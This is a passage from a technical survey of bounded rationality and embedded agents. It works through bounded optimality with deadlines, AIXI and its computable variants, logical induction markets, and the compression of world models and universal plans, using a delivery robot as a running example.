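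An uncertain deadline can make it worthwhile to run several procedures. If the agent runs all three in order, the 2-second procedure finishes at 2 seconds and the 5-second procedure at 7 seconds. The 7-second procedure would finish at 14 seconds, after the last possible deadline. The program is therefore worth

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

where 0.5 is the probability that the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.3 the probability that it falls later.

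This beats the 7-second procedure alone, which earns 0.7 with probability 0.3. But it only ties with the 5-second procedure alone, so the example shows little advantage in running procedures in sequence. The tie arises because all three procedures provide 0.1 of quality per second. With a uniform deadline, a quick procedure is worth running first only if it provides more quality per second than the one that follows. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it before the 5-second procedure would be worth 0.30, while the best single procedure would be worth 0.25.

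These results assume that the agent gets a warning when the deadline arrives and can act at once. Russell and Subramanian leave out the case without a warning, in which the agent risks missing the deadline if it keeps computing, like a researcher who keeps improving a paper while a rival may be about to publish the same result.

Finding the best sequence of procedures is fairly easy. A worse answer is useless once the agent has a better one, so the designer need only consider sequences in which each procedure gives a better answer than the last. Forty procedures still allow about a trillion such sequences. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds up the best one step by step, in time proportional to the procedures' total running time multiplied by the square of their number. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, and so on up to 40 seconds, that product is about 1.3 million.

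### Sorting mail

They tested the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine jams if one arrives before it has dealt with the last. The deadline for each letter is therefore the unknown arrival time of the next. The machine gets a warning of each arrival, so it can avoid a jam by acting on its best answer so far. If it has no answer yet, it puts the letter in a reject bin.

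The machine could choose from 40 neural networks. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent after one second, 83 per cent after two and 99 per cent after five. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network with a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time.

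Both the best sequence and the best single network earned the most per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence earned about 7 per cent more on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. When letters came slowly, the gain came from running a quick network first, so that the machine had some answer and rejected fewer letters. The 7 per cent figure depends on an assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorting office might gain more or less. The result still supports giving an agent several default behaviours to fall back on when deadlines vary, from crude and fast to sophisticated and slow.

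### Best up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is hard to work with, because a trivial change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, on the model of complexity theory. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

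V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

Here V\* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M made k times as fast. The program needs only a faster machine to do at least as well as any rival. An algorithm whose running time has the best possible growth rate is a special case, in which utility depends only on getting a correct answer quickly.

This looser standard makes theorems easier to prove, but the delivery robot's late program meets it with a constant k of only 1.5. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met it in a nontrivial environment, unless k were enormous. A designer could reasonably accept this standard before choosing the hardware, but not afterwards.

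The looser standard does allow a universal program, which works for many kinds of time pressure. To build one, the designer finds the best program for a very short fixed deadline, then for deadlines twice as long, four times as long, and so on, and runs these programs one after another. With the three procedures from the earlier example and a first deadline of 1 second, the result is:

| Deadline | Best procedure | Finishes on the original machine | Finishes on a machine four times as fast |
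|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | none | – | – |
| 2 seconds | 2-second | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2-second | 4 seconds | 1 second |
| 8 seconds | 7-second | 11 seconds | 2.75 seconds |

If the real deadline is uniform over 10 seconds, this program is worth about 0.55 on the faster machine, more than twice the value of the best program on the original one, 0.25. Part of that gain comes from the hardware. A designer who knew the distribution could get 0.58 from the faster machine by running the 7-second procedure alone. On the original machine, the universal program is worth only 0.16.

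Russell and Subramanian prove that a fourfold speed-up is enough in general if each component is exactly the best for its own deadline. If the components are only asymptotically best, the universal program needs four times the largest speed-up that any of them needs. The factor of four arises for the same reason as in the doubling schedule for contract algorithms. With this speed-up, in sufficiently complex environments, the universal program's worst-case answer is at every moment at least as good as that of a program built for one particular kind of time pressure and running on the original machine.

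The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a warning when it arrives is enough. With a fixed time cost there is no warning, and the right time to stop depends on the cost, so the designer has to supply a target quality, the quality at which the specialized program would have acted. The construction therefore reduces what the designer must know about time pressure but doesn't eliminate it.

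### Who finds the best program, and for which world?

Under bounded optimality, someone other than the agent must find the best program for it to run. Russell and Subramanian (1995) could not yet identify the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. They could construct the best sequence from a list of ready-made procedures, but expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for richer classes of program. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, still describes a rigorous model of how an agent's policies interact with its budgets as a research goal.

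The designer can get some of the way by learning from experience. Suppose each learned procedure has a quality within ε of the best possible for its running time, and the designer's estimate of each quality is within d of the truth. Russell and Subramanian show that the resulting program then falls short of the best one by at most

ε + 2d

The estimation error counts twice because the chosen program may look better than it is while a better one looks worse. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. These conditions hold only with high probability, and the learning takes place outside the agent, before it has any deadlines.

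The best program also depends on the probabilities that the designer gives to different environments, which the definition doesn't specify. The 5-second procedure is a best program if the deadline is uniformly distributed over 10 seconds. If the deadline always comes at 4 seconds, that procedure scores 0, while the 2-second one scores 0.2. A designer who was certain of every detail of a single environment could write a bounded-optimal program that ignored its sensors and produced the right actions in order, but it would be useless in any other environment.

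An agent that is already running gets even less help, because searching for a better program takes machine time that its other computations need to meet their deadlines. Some programs that the machine can run rewrite themselves, and the best program will do so if rewriting is worth the time it takes. But a mediocre program can't use this fact to work out when or how to rewrite itself.

Bounded optimality is therefore mainly a standard for designers, and a good one. A designer who will never find the best program can still run two candidates on the same machine in the same environments and keep the better one. Perfect rationality doesn't help the designer choose when both candidates fall far short of it.

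### When the world computes the agent

Russell and Subramanian still treat the machine as separate from the world, so nothing in the environment can slow or damage the processor or alter the program. Orseau and Ring remove this separation in two stages in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They wanted to combine bounded optimality with a measure of intelligence under which AIXI scores highest. AIXI is a poor model of an embedded agent, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

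In the first stage, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which can read and change them, but an ideal outside device still runs the code instantly. Even with instant computation, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for that agent's code and gives the agent a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

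In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ whatever that part of the world contains at time t. The value of a history up to time t − 1 is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ. The factor ρ is the probability of πₜ given the history so far, u is the utility, and γₜ is the weight given to utility at time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all initial programs up to some maximum length. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

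The formula has no separate terms for percepts, actions or computing time. The designer chooses π₁, and the world's rules then determine how many steps of computation the agent gets. For example, ρ gives the probability that the delivery robot's processor overheats and slows down.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and change at every step according to a simple rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if one is 25 diagonal cells away, the agent has about 100 steps to detect it, decide what to do and do it. The agent computes by the same grid steps that move the glider, so the rules of the grid imply a deadline without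 anyone having to specify one.

Computation can also have effects other than delay. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. But the box contains a thermometer, and if the agent's computer gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes. Soares uses the game to argue against theories that separate the agent from its environment. The game is also a problem for Russell and Subramanian's definitions, in which the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Under those definitions, two programs that always act identically have the same value, even if one of them would overheat the computer and lose the prizes. Orseau and Ring's formula can assign the two programs different values.

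Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's theory requires the designer to supply ρ, which already contains the designer's beliefs about the world, so the theory explains little about how an agent could learn what world it is in. Orseau and Ring admit that we greatly lack insight into ρ. *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more basic objection. The theory defines a good agent by imagining a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks a program to put into it, but an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to think about how to think.

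Both objections are fair, and the one about the outside designer applies equally to bounded optimality. Orseau and Ring point out that real programmers are also part of the environment. But they don't limit the time anyone has to find the best π₁, so they place only the agent's computation in the world, not the designer's.

### Agents as automata in a bigger world

In *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Alex Lewandowski and colleagues drop the outside designer's utility function and ask what an embedded agent of limited size can do. According to the big world hypothesis, the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on one solution.

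Lewandowski and colleagues use an environment that, like the Game of Life, is both universal and local. Universal means it can carry out any computation, and local means what happens in each cell depends only on nearby cells, by the same rule everywhere. An agent is a finite automaton inside this environment, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. They prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary decision-maker in a world it can only partly observe.

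An embedded agent's finite size limits what it can do. An automaton with ten internal bits has 1,024 states, so if its input never changes, it must begin to repeat within 1,024 steps. Prediction also gets harder the further ahead the agent looks. In the Game of Life, the state of one cell after ten steps depends on a square of 441 cells. After 100 steps it depends on a square of 40,401 cells, and with enough steps the square becomes larger than the agent.

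An embedded agent also generally can't observe and respond to its world as fast as the world changes, because the environment may take several of its own steps to carry out one step of the automaton. This point comes closest to the problem of deadlines, but it is only a remark in one of the proofs, and the main theorems concern size.

Those theorems use a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

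K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and in the second term that program can use the agent's past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also has almost none, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Interactivity is high only if behaviour is complex but follows from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues show that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve rises with its capacity.

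To show that a larger agent can achieve more, they describe one that simulates a smaller agent and searches all of its possible futures for the best next output. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation, but their proof limits only the agent's size, not its running time. With a deadline, such an agent would have the same problem as the slow chess program.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent maximizing interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Russell and Subramanian had earlier suggested something similar, that an agent too small for its world would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete. The newer result, though, holds largely by construction. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, so in practice Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much better a predictor does when it keeps learning than when they freeze it. That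 difference is zero if the predictor stops learning.

In the experiments, the agent had no outside world, and its only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One part of the agent learned to predict its future actions. Another part, a neural network, learned to choose actions that a frozen copy of the predictor would get wrong and a learning copy would get right. A network with only linear layers continued to do this, producing a slowly changing wave. A standard nonlinear network collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network deeper raised its interactivity considerably, while making it wider helped only a little.

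The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that an unstable training method may partly explain why the nonlinear ones failed. The results are some evidence that standard networks have trouble adapting indefinitely. The experiment didn't test deadlines, because nothing in it changed while the agent was computing.

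## Reasoners whose guarantees hold only in the long run

A designer who aims for bounded optimality must find the best program for one machine. Other theorists define an agent that learns, and prove that its beliefs or actions eventually become good in every environment of some very wide class. Only a proof can guarantee this, because nobody could test an agent in so many environments. However, an agent with a deadline may have to act before its beliefs or actions become good.

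A typical theorem of this kind states that for every margin ε there is a step N after which the agent's error always stays below ε, but it doesn't limit the size of N. If N is a trillion, a robot that makes ten predictions a second takes about 3,200 years to reach it. We could replace the robot's first trillion predictions with random numbers, and the theorem would still hold for the robot. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful here because it gives a number of samples, such as 740 for a margin of 0.05, which a designer can compare with the time available.

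Some theorems provide a convergence rate, but often only for an average. Suppose a robot's average loss over its first n decisions is at most 10/√n. After a million decisions, the average is at most 0.01, but the total can be as high as 10,000. If each collision adds a loss of 50, the bound allows 200 collisions.

A single loss can also end an agent's learning. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It has too little time to learn to recharge itself, so Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities.

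### AIXI in one formula

Hutter's own ideal agent, AIXI, starts from scratch. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, gives a formula for its choice that amounts to this:

action at step k = arg maxₐₖ Σₑₖ maxₐₖ₊₁ Σₑₖ₊₁ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σₚ 2^(−length of p)

Here aₖ and eₖ are the action and the percept at step k, rₖ is the reward in that percept, and m is the last step the agent plans for. The final sum runs over every program p that outputs the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ. Each such program is a hypothesis about the world, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. The rest of the formula multiplies the weight of each possible future by its total reward, then alternates between summing over percepts and choosing the best action. "Arg max" means the action with the largest result.

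With two actions, two percepts and a plan of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ possible futures, or about a million, which a computer can go through. The obstacle is the sum over programs, which has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs run forever without producing the next percept. No general method can identify all of those, so a machine evaluating the formula exactly would never finish calculating its first action.

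A machine can approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Hutter notes that its provisional choice eventually settles on the right action, but that convergence is extremely slow and nobody can ever be sure it has happened. For example, the choice might be "brake" after a minute, change to "drive on" after a year, and later change back to "brake" permanently. A robot that acts on its provisional choice after a tenth of a second is using an anytime algorithm with no known performance profile.

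### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

Hutter's first attempt at a computable version limits the hypotheses to programs at most l bits long that run for at most time t. He rejects it because it still searches every possible future by brute force, and outperforms only agents that do the same. He points out that a chess player that searches this way plays very badly in any reasonable time.

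His improved version, AIXItl, considers programs for choosing actions instead. In each cycle, every program recommends an action and claims a value, which is an estimate of the future reward it can expect. AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim. A program that always claimed the maximum would win every time, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that they never claim more than their true expected reward, by AIXI's standard. The procedure is as follows:

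1. Write out every string of a chosen length L and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value.
2. Keep the programs that have such proofs and are at most l bits long.
3. In each cycle, run all of them on the history so far. If a program takes longer than t, stop it and set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim, read the next percept and return to step 3.

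Hutter proves that in every situation, AIXItl claims at least as high a value as any program that meets the limits on length, time and proof. Because the claims are never too high, the winner's true value is at least what it claims. However, the theorem compares claimed values rather than true ones, so a program worth 0.9 that can prove only 0.6 loses to one worth 0.7 that can prove all of it. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but take too long to justify their actions. A program may also have to continue a strategy that another program began, which he compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

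The time per cycle is of order 2ˡ × t. If l is 100 and t is one millisecond, then

2¹⁰⁰ × 0.001 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ seconds ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ years

which is about 3 billion times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of text, too short for most useful programs. To finish a cycle in a tenth of a second at one millisecond per program, AIXItl would have to limit itself to programs of 6 bits, of which there are 64.

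The factor 2ˡ counts every string of l bits, though fewer will have proofs. But finding the proofs takes a set-up time of order L² × 2ᴸ, and Hutter expects L to be much larger than l. Even if L were only 200, a machine that performed a billion steps per second would need about 2 × 10⁴⁸ years before its first action. Another of his constructions removes the factor 2ˡ but needs an even longer set-up.

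Hutter separates how much an agent has to experience from how much it has to compute. In his example, AIXI could learn to decrypt messages after few observations, because "factor the public number, then decrypt" is a short program. It would still have to factor the number, and he grants that no practical set-up time would let AIXItl do so.

AIXItl guarantees nothing useful to a robot that must act within a tenth of a second, because it can take up to 10³⁰ times as long as the programs it matches, which run in time t. The theorem does show that a single short program could match all the others if time didn't matter.

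### Hypotheses that always finish

Katayama's version, called UCAI, excludes programs that run forever by taking its environment models from programming languages in which every program is certain to finish, such as typed lambda calculi. These languages use type rules to forbid endless loops. UCAI has no limit on program length, so it still considers infinitely many hypotheses.

UCAI handles an infinite sum with a form of lazy evaluation. It represents the value of each action as an endless stream of digits and computes only as many as it needs. If one action is worth 0.731… and another 0.728…, the first two decimal digits are enough to choose between them. If the two values are equal, the comparison never ends. Katayama avoids this by randomly setting the least significant bits of each hypothesis's prior probability, so that a tie has probability zero.

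Katayama claims that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl because UCAI's languages can simulate a Turing machine with any time limit. The comparison fits Hutter's rejected first version better, since AIXItl itself limits the programs that choose actions rather than the hypotheses about the world.

UCAI reaches a decision with probability 1, whereas AIXI never does, but this guarantee doesn't limit how long the decision takes. A program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ before each output is also certain to finish. Katayama requires each step of a model to end, but not within any fixed time. Even with a fixed limit on each step, there would still be infinitely many programs to add up. Choosing between actions of nearly equal value can also take very long, although a wrong choice loses almost no value. Katayama suggests ignoring such small differences in practice, which is sensible for any agent with a deadline.

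### A market in unproven statements

An agent that must act before its calculation ends needs some belief about what the result would have been. Ordinary probability theory is little help. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by allowing impossible states of nature, but an agent still has to decide how probable each one is.

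*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects to recommending ordinary probabilities for unfinished computations, because making those probabilities obey the laws of probability itself takes computation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) weaken the requirement that probabilities obey these laws, and treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3.

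A separate process slowly publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. A gain or loss is possible if the trader's holdings would produce it under some assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Suppose each share pays $1 if its statement is true. If the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who bought one share a day would gain 50 cents a day once the proof appeared. A trader can also profit without knowing which statement is true. If "A or B" is a theorem, and shares cost 20 cents in A and 30 cents in B, ten of each cost $5 and will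 be worth at least $10 because at least one of the statements is true.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can do this. Their algorithm lists the traders and combines them into a single firm, giving each a fixed budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. Every day it chooses prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Since the firm could exploit the market if any trader could, no trader can.

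Such prices exist because traders must respond to prices gradually. If a trader bought the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other, no price would balance the market. If the trader instead buys less as the price approaches 50 cents, and then gradually begins to sell, there is a price at which it does neither.

### Prices that anticipate proofs

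Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and it takes longer and longer on larger inputs. For each n, the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but the only way to prove it is to run the program. The market's price for the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program needs another million days to finish. The same holds for any list of theorems that a program can generate efficiently.

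Suppose the price kept falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. It would never risk more than $1, and it would gain at least 10 cents each time, so its total profit would grow without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price can fall below 90 cents only a finite number of times.

When a list of statements has no pattern that a fast program could detect, prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. An interrupted agent needs this kind of belief. If 30 per cent of a robot's unfinished calculations would have ended in "brake", and no quick computation can distinguish them from the rest, the robot should give "brake" a probability of about 0.3.

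### How long the market takes

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls the criterion feasible, meaning that a program can meet it. This does not guarantee that the program can do so on a given machine by a given time.

The proof allows an enormous number of mistakes. The algorithm gives the kth trader on its list a weight of 2^(−k−b) when that trader has a budget of b dollars. The inequalities in the proof then allow the trader to gain up to about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $2, that is about 10³¹ dollars, or 10³² purchases with a profit of 10 cents each. The market may learn much faster, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

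No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, the date after which the market will price the theorem within that margin of $1. Suppose one could. We could then decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof and also checking, for each margin, whether the price was still too low after the calculated date. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement eventually stays some distance below $1. But no program can decide provability for every statement. The argument only rules out a program that works for every theorem, so a limited class of theorems could still have usable dates.

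The market's "days" have no fixed length either. If a trader takes n³ steps on day n, a machine that performs a billion steps per second needs one second to run it on day 1,000 and more than 11 days on day 100,000. The algorithm must also check each trader's losses in every assignment of truth values that fits the published theorems, and 100 basic statements allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. The total running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for it, but they call it "abysmal". *ARCHES* notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task requires.

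A robot also cannot make the algorithm work first on the question it has to answer, such as one about a particular pedestrian. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that satisfies the criterion still satisfies it after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. All the prices a robot consults during its working life could therefore be wrong without contradicting any of the theorems.

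They suggest building a practical version for a narrow subject, with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it predicts well by a deadline, since the theorems about the full market would not settle this.

### Testing promises of reward

The market produces beliefs but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an account of choice that also does not assume logical omniscience. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that predict rewards for particular actions. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward come true.

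In the delivery robot example, utilities again range from 0 for a collision to 1 for driving on through an empty lane. After an alarm, one hypothesis recommends driving on and predicts a utility of 1, while another recommends braking and predicts 0.98. When the robot tests them, driving on yields only 0.46 on average, and braking always yields 0.98. After ten tests, driving on has yielded about 5.4 less in total than the first hypothesis predicted, so the robot stops believing that hypothesis and brakes.

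A hypothesis whose promises always come true sets a minimum for the agent's long-run average reward. If the agent kept earning less, it would have reason to follow that hypothesis instead. This holds even if the hypothesis contains neither a proof nor a correct model of the world.

This helps with the agent that proves it should take 5 dollars instead of 10. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly and tests its hypotheses will sometimes take the 10-dollar bill and find that it gets 10 dollars. It learns the results of an action by trying it, so a false "if" statement about an action it hasn't tried can't mislead it forever.

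Testing actions can cause serious harm, however. Ten tests of driving on after an alarm would hit about five pedestrians. If the tests come at decisions 1, 10, 100 and so on, there are only seven in the first million, and their effect on the average disappears in the long run. But they never stop, and an average over infinitely many decisions doesn't show whether the next one is a test. A robot could use this method safely only where the worst outcome of every action it might test is tolerable.

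Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for agents that play against each other. Folk theorems are results in game theory that describe which outcomes repeated play can sustain, and they usually allow many. Two robots may know that they will eventually settle into some stable pattern at a crossing, but neither can predict from this what the other will do the first time they meet.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

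Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, change AIXI so that the agent is part of what it predicts. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour as well as its surroundings. The agent starts by assigning a probability to every computable universe, higher for simpler ones, and predicts both its next percept and its own next action.

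An agent's own action can then be evidence about the rest of the world. If a second robot with the same program is approaching the crossing, an agent of the new kind expects that robot to probably act as it does, so when it decides to brake, it concludes that the other robot is more likely to be braking too. Two such agents can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal is the rational choice under standard game theory. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way.

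Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the real universe. That condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents as complex as the agent itself, so the paper uses reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that randomise to avoid contradiction, to meet it. The framework therefore addresses an agent's uncertainty about itself but sets no limit on how long its reasoning takes. An oracle answers at once, whereas the diagonal arguments show that no real prediction method can be fast for every program.

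A robot could use the basic idea without an oracle. It could count how often the other robot has braked in situations where the robot itself braked, and the count would be ready well within a tenth of a second. The convergence theorem does not apply to that count, so the designer would have to test whether it is accurate enough.

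## Preparing answers before they are needed

An agent or its designer can often do the slow part of a calculation before a decision is due. For example, a robot that has already counted how often another robot brakes does not have to work out at the crossing how likely that robot is to brake. The agent or designer first has to decide which queries the agent will need to answer.

### Which queries an agent needs

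In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, Wentworth notes that an agent need not be able to answer every query its modelling language can express. He says it is hard to determine which queries a minimal agent needs, because that depends on the agent's decision theory. An agent with a probabilistic model needs at least some way to update on evidence. To choose actions, it also needs optimization queries. Wentworth suggests looking for a class of these that the agent can solve correctly and quickly and that leads to good results in a wide variety of environments.

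The agent can update lazily, by storing each reading and looking it up only if a query needs it. This saves it from recalculating the probability of every state whenever a reading arrives. If the delivery robot has 50 sensors and only three help determine whether a pedestrian is in the lane, a query about the pedestrian uses those three readings, and the robot may never process the rest.

Lazy updating reduces the total work, but it leaves the remaining work until the query arrives, when the agent may not have time to finish it. Suppose the robot needs 0.05 seconds to interpret a camera frame and gets a new frame every 0.1 seconds. If it interprets each frame on arrival, it always has a recent estimate ready. If it stores 30 frames and interprets them only when it has to decide, it needs 1.5 seconds. Lazy updating therefore suits data that the agent will probably never use, or will have plenty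 of time to process.

Stored data also take up memory. Wentworth wants a data structure that summarizes the inputs in a form suited to the queries of interest, and sees this as an obvious use for abstraction. Abstraction here means discarding information that future queries are unlikely to need. In the robot's chain of camera frames, the current probability of a pedestrian summarizes all the earlier frames for any query about what happens next, but it doesn't help answer a query about when the pedestrian stepped into the lane.

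### How small a world model can be

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, worked out how much of a world model a designer can discard without changing any prediction. They wanted small simulated worlds for testing AI systems, but their mathematics also applies to an agent's model of its own surroundings. They describe the agent's situation by an interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. No agent can tell apart two world models with the same interface, so the designer can choose whichever is more convenient.

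The standard way to shrink a model is bisimulation, which merges states that behave identically. Suppose the robot's model records which of eight colours a pedestrian's coat is, and the colour never affects any outcome. Bisimulation merges the eight states that differ only in coat colour into one.

Bisimulation does not always find the smallest model. Suppose a lamp at the crossing is stuck either on or off, with equal probability, and the robot has not looked at it yet. One model has three states: "not yet seen", "on" and "off". No two of them behave identically, so bisimulation can't merge any. But a model with only "on" and "off" produces outcomes with the same probabilities if it starts in either state with equal probability. The "not yet seen" state is redundant because its predictions are the average of the other two states' predictions.

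Rosas and colleagues show that a designer can always remove this sort of redundancy from a model with finitely many states by allowing negative numbers in place of some probabilities. The reduced model still gives the right probability for every outcome, but nobody can simulate it by drawing one state after another, and its states no longer have a clear meaning.

The two-state lamp model would also be useless as the robot's memory, because the robot can't know which state the model is in until it has looked. An agent needs a model whose state it can work out from its past actions and percepts. Rosas and colleagues prove that there is a unique smallest such model, called the ε-transducer. It treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes, whatever the agent does next. The lamp's ε-transducer has three states.

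How much this saves depends on the world. If the robot's camera always shows correctly whether the lane is empty, 30 frames can form about a billion histories, but the ε-transducer needs only two states because only the last frame matters. If the camera sometimes makes mistakes, nearly every history gives a slightly different probability, and an exact method can merge almost none of them. The robot can still represent the history by a single number and update it quickly, so the number of states is a poor predictor of how long a query takes.

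Rosas and colleagues require the smaller model to reproduce every prediction exactly, and leave approximate reduction for later research. An agent that has fewer queries to answer can discard much more information. If the robot has only one last choice to make, between braking and driving on, it only has to remember whether the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.02, although it would need the exact probability if it had to keep updating it.

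Other queries require storing more data. To find out what led to a collision, an investigator would like to run the model backwards, but Rosas and colleagues show that many models can't run backwards and still produce the same interface. They propose instead keeping a table of the joint probability of each starting state and current state. A model with 1,000 states then needs a million numbers instead of 1,000. They conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose.

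### A table with an action for every history

A designer could also store the robot's actions instead of a model. At each step, the robot would look up its history in a table and do what the table says. If it receives ten bits per step, it has received 100 bits after ten steps, and the table needs

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

entries for the tenth step alone. The robot could find the right entry quickly, by following one branch for each of the 100 bits. But even at one bit per entry, the table would fill about 5 million billion drives of 30 terabytes each.

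Researchers have argued about a version of this idea. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Schoppers proposed planners that start from a goal but no particular initial situation, and specify a reaction for every situation they anticipate. He called the result a universal plan. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions the agent can carry out immediately, and argued that such plans are nearly always too big to store.

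Ginsberg's argument compares the number of plans with the number of circuits that could represent them. Suppose the robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors and the plan only has to say whether to act. There are 2ⁿ situations, and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) plans. A circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate, and each connection can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, so the number of circuits with g gates is at most

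16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

The number of possible circuits doesn't reach the number of plans until circuits have about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, or about 15 billion for 40. Most plans therefore need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors, no matter how long the designer works on them.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same counting argument would show that vision is impossible, because most functions of a million pixels also need impossibly large circuits. Useful functions have structure that makes them much easier to compute than typical functions. Agents can also use memory, whereas Ginsberg's universal plans depend only on the current sensor readings.

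Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program, Blockhead, that copies any stack of labelled blocks, and demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. It chooses its steps with a circuit of 152 gates. It marks the lowest block of the stack it is copying, finds another block with the same label, removes whatever is on top of that block, puts the block in place, and moves up by one. It never represents the whole arrangement, because the identity of the blocks it removes doesn't matter.

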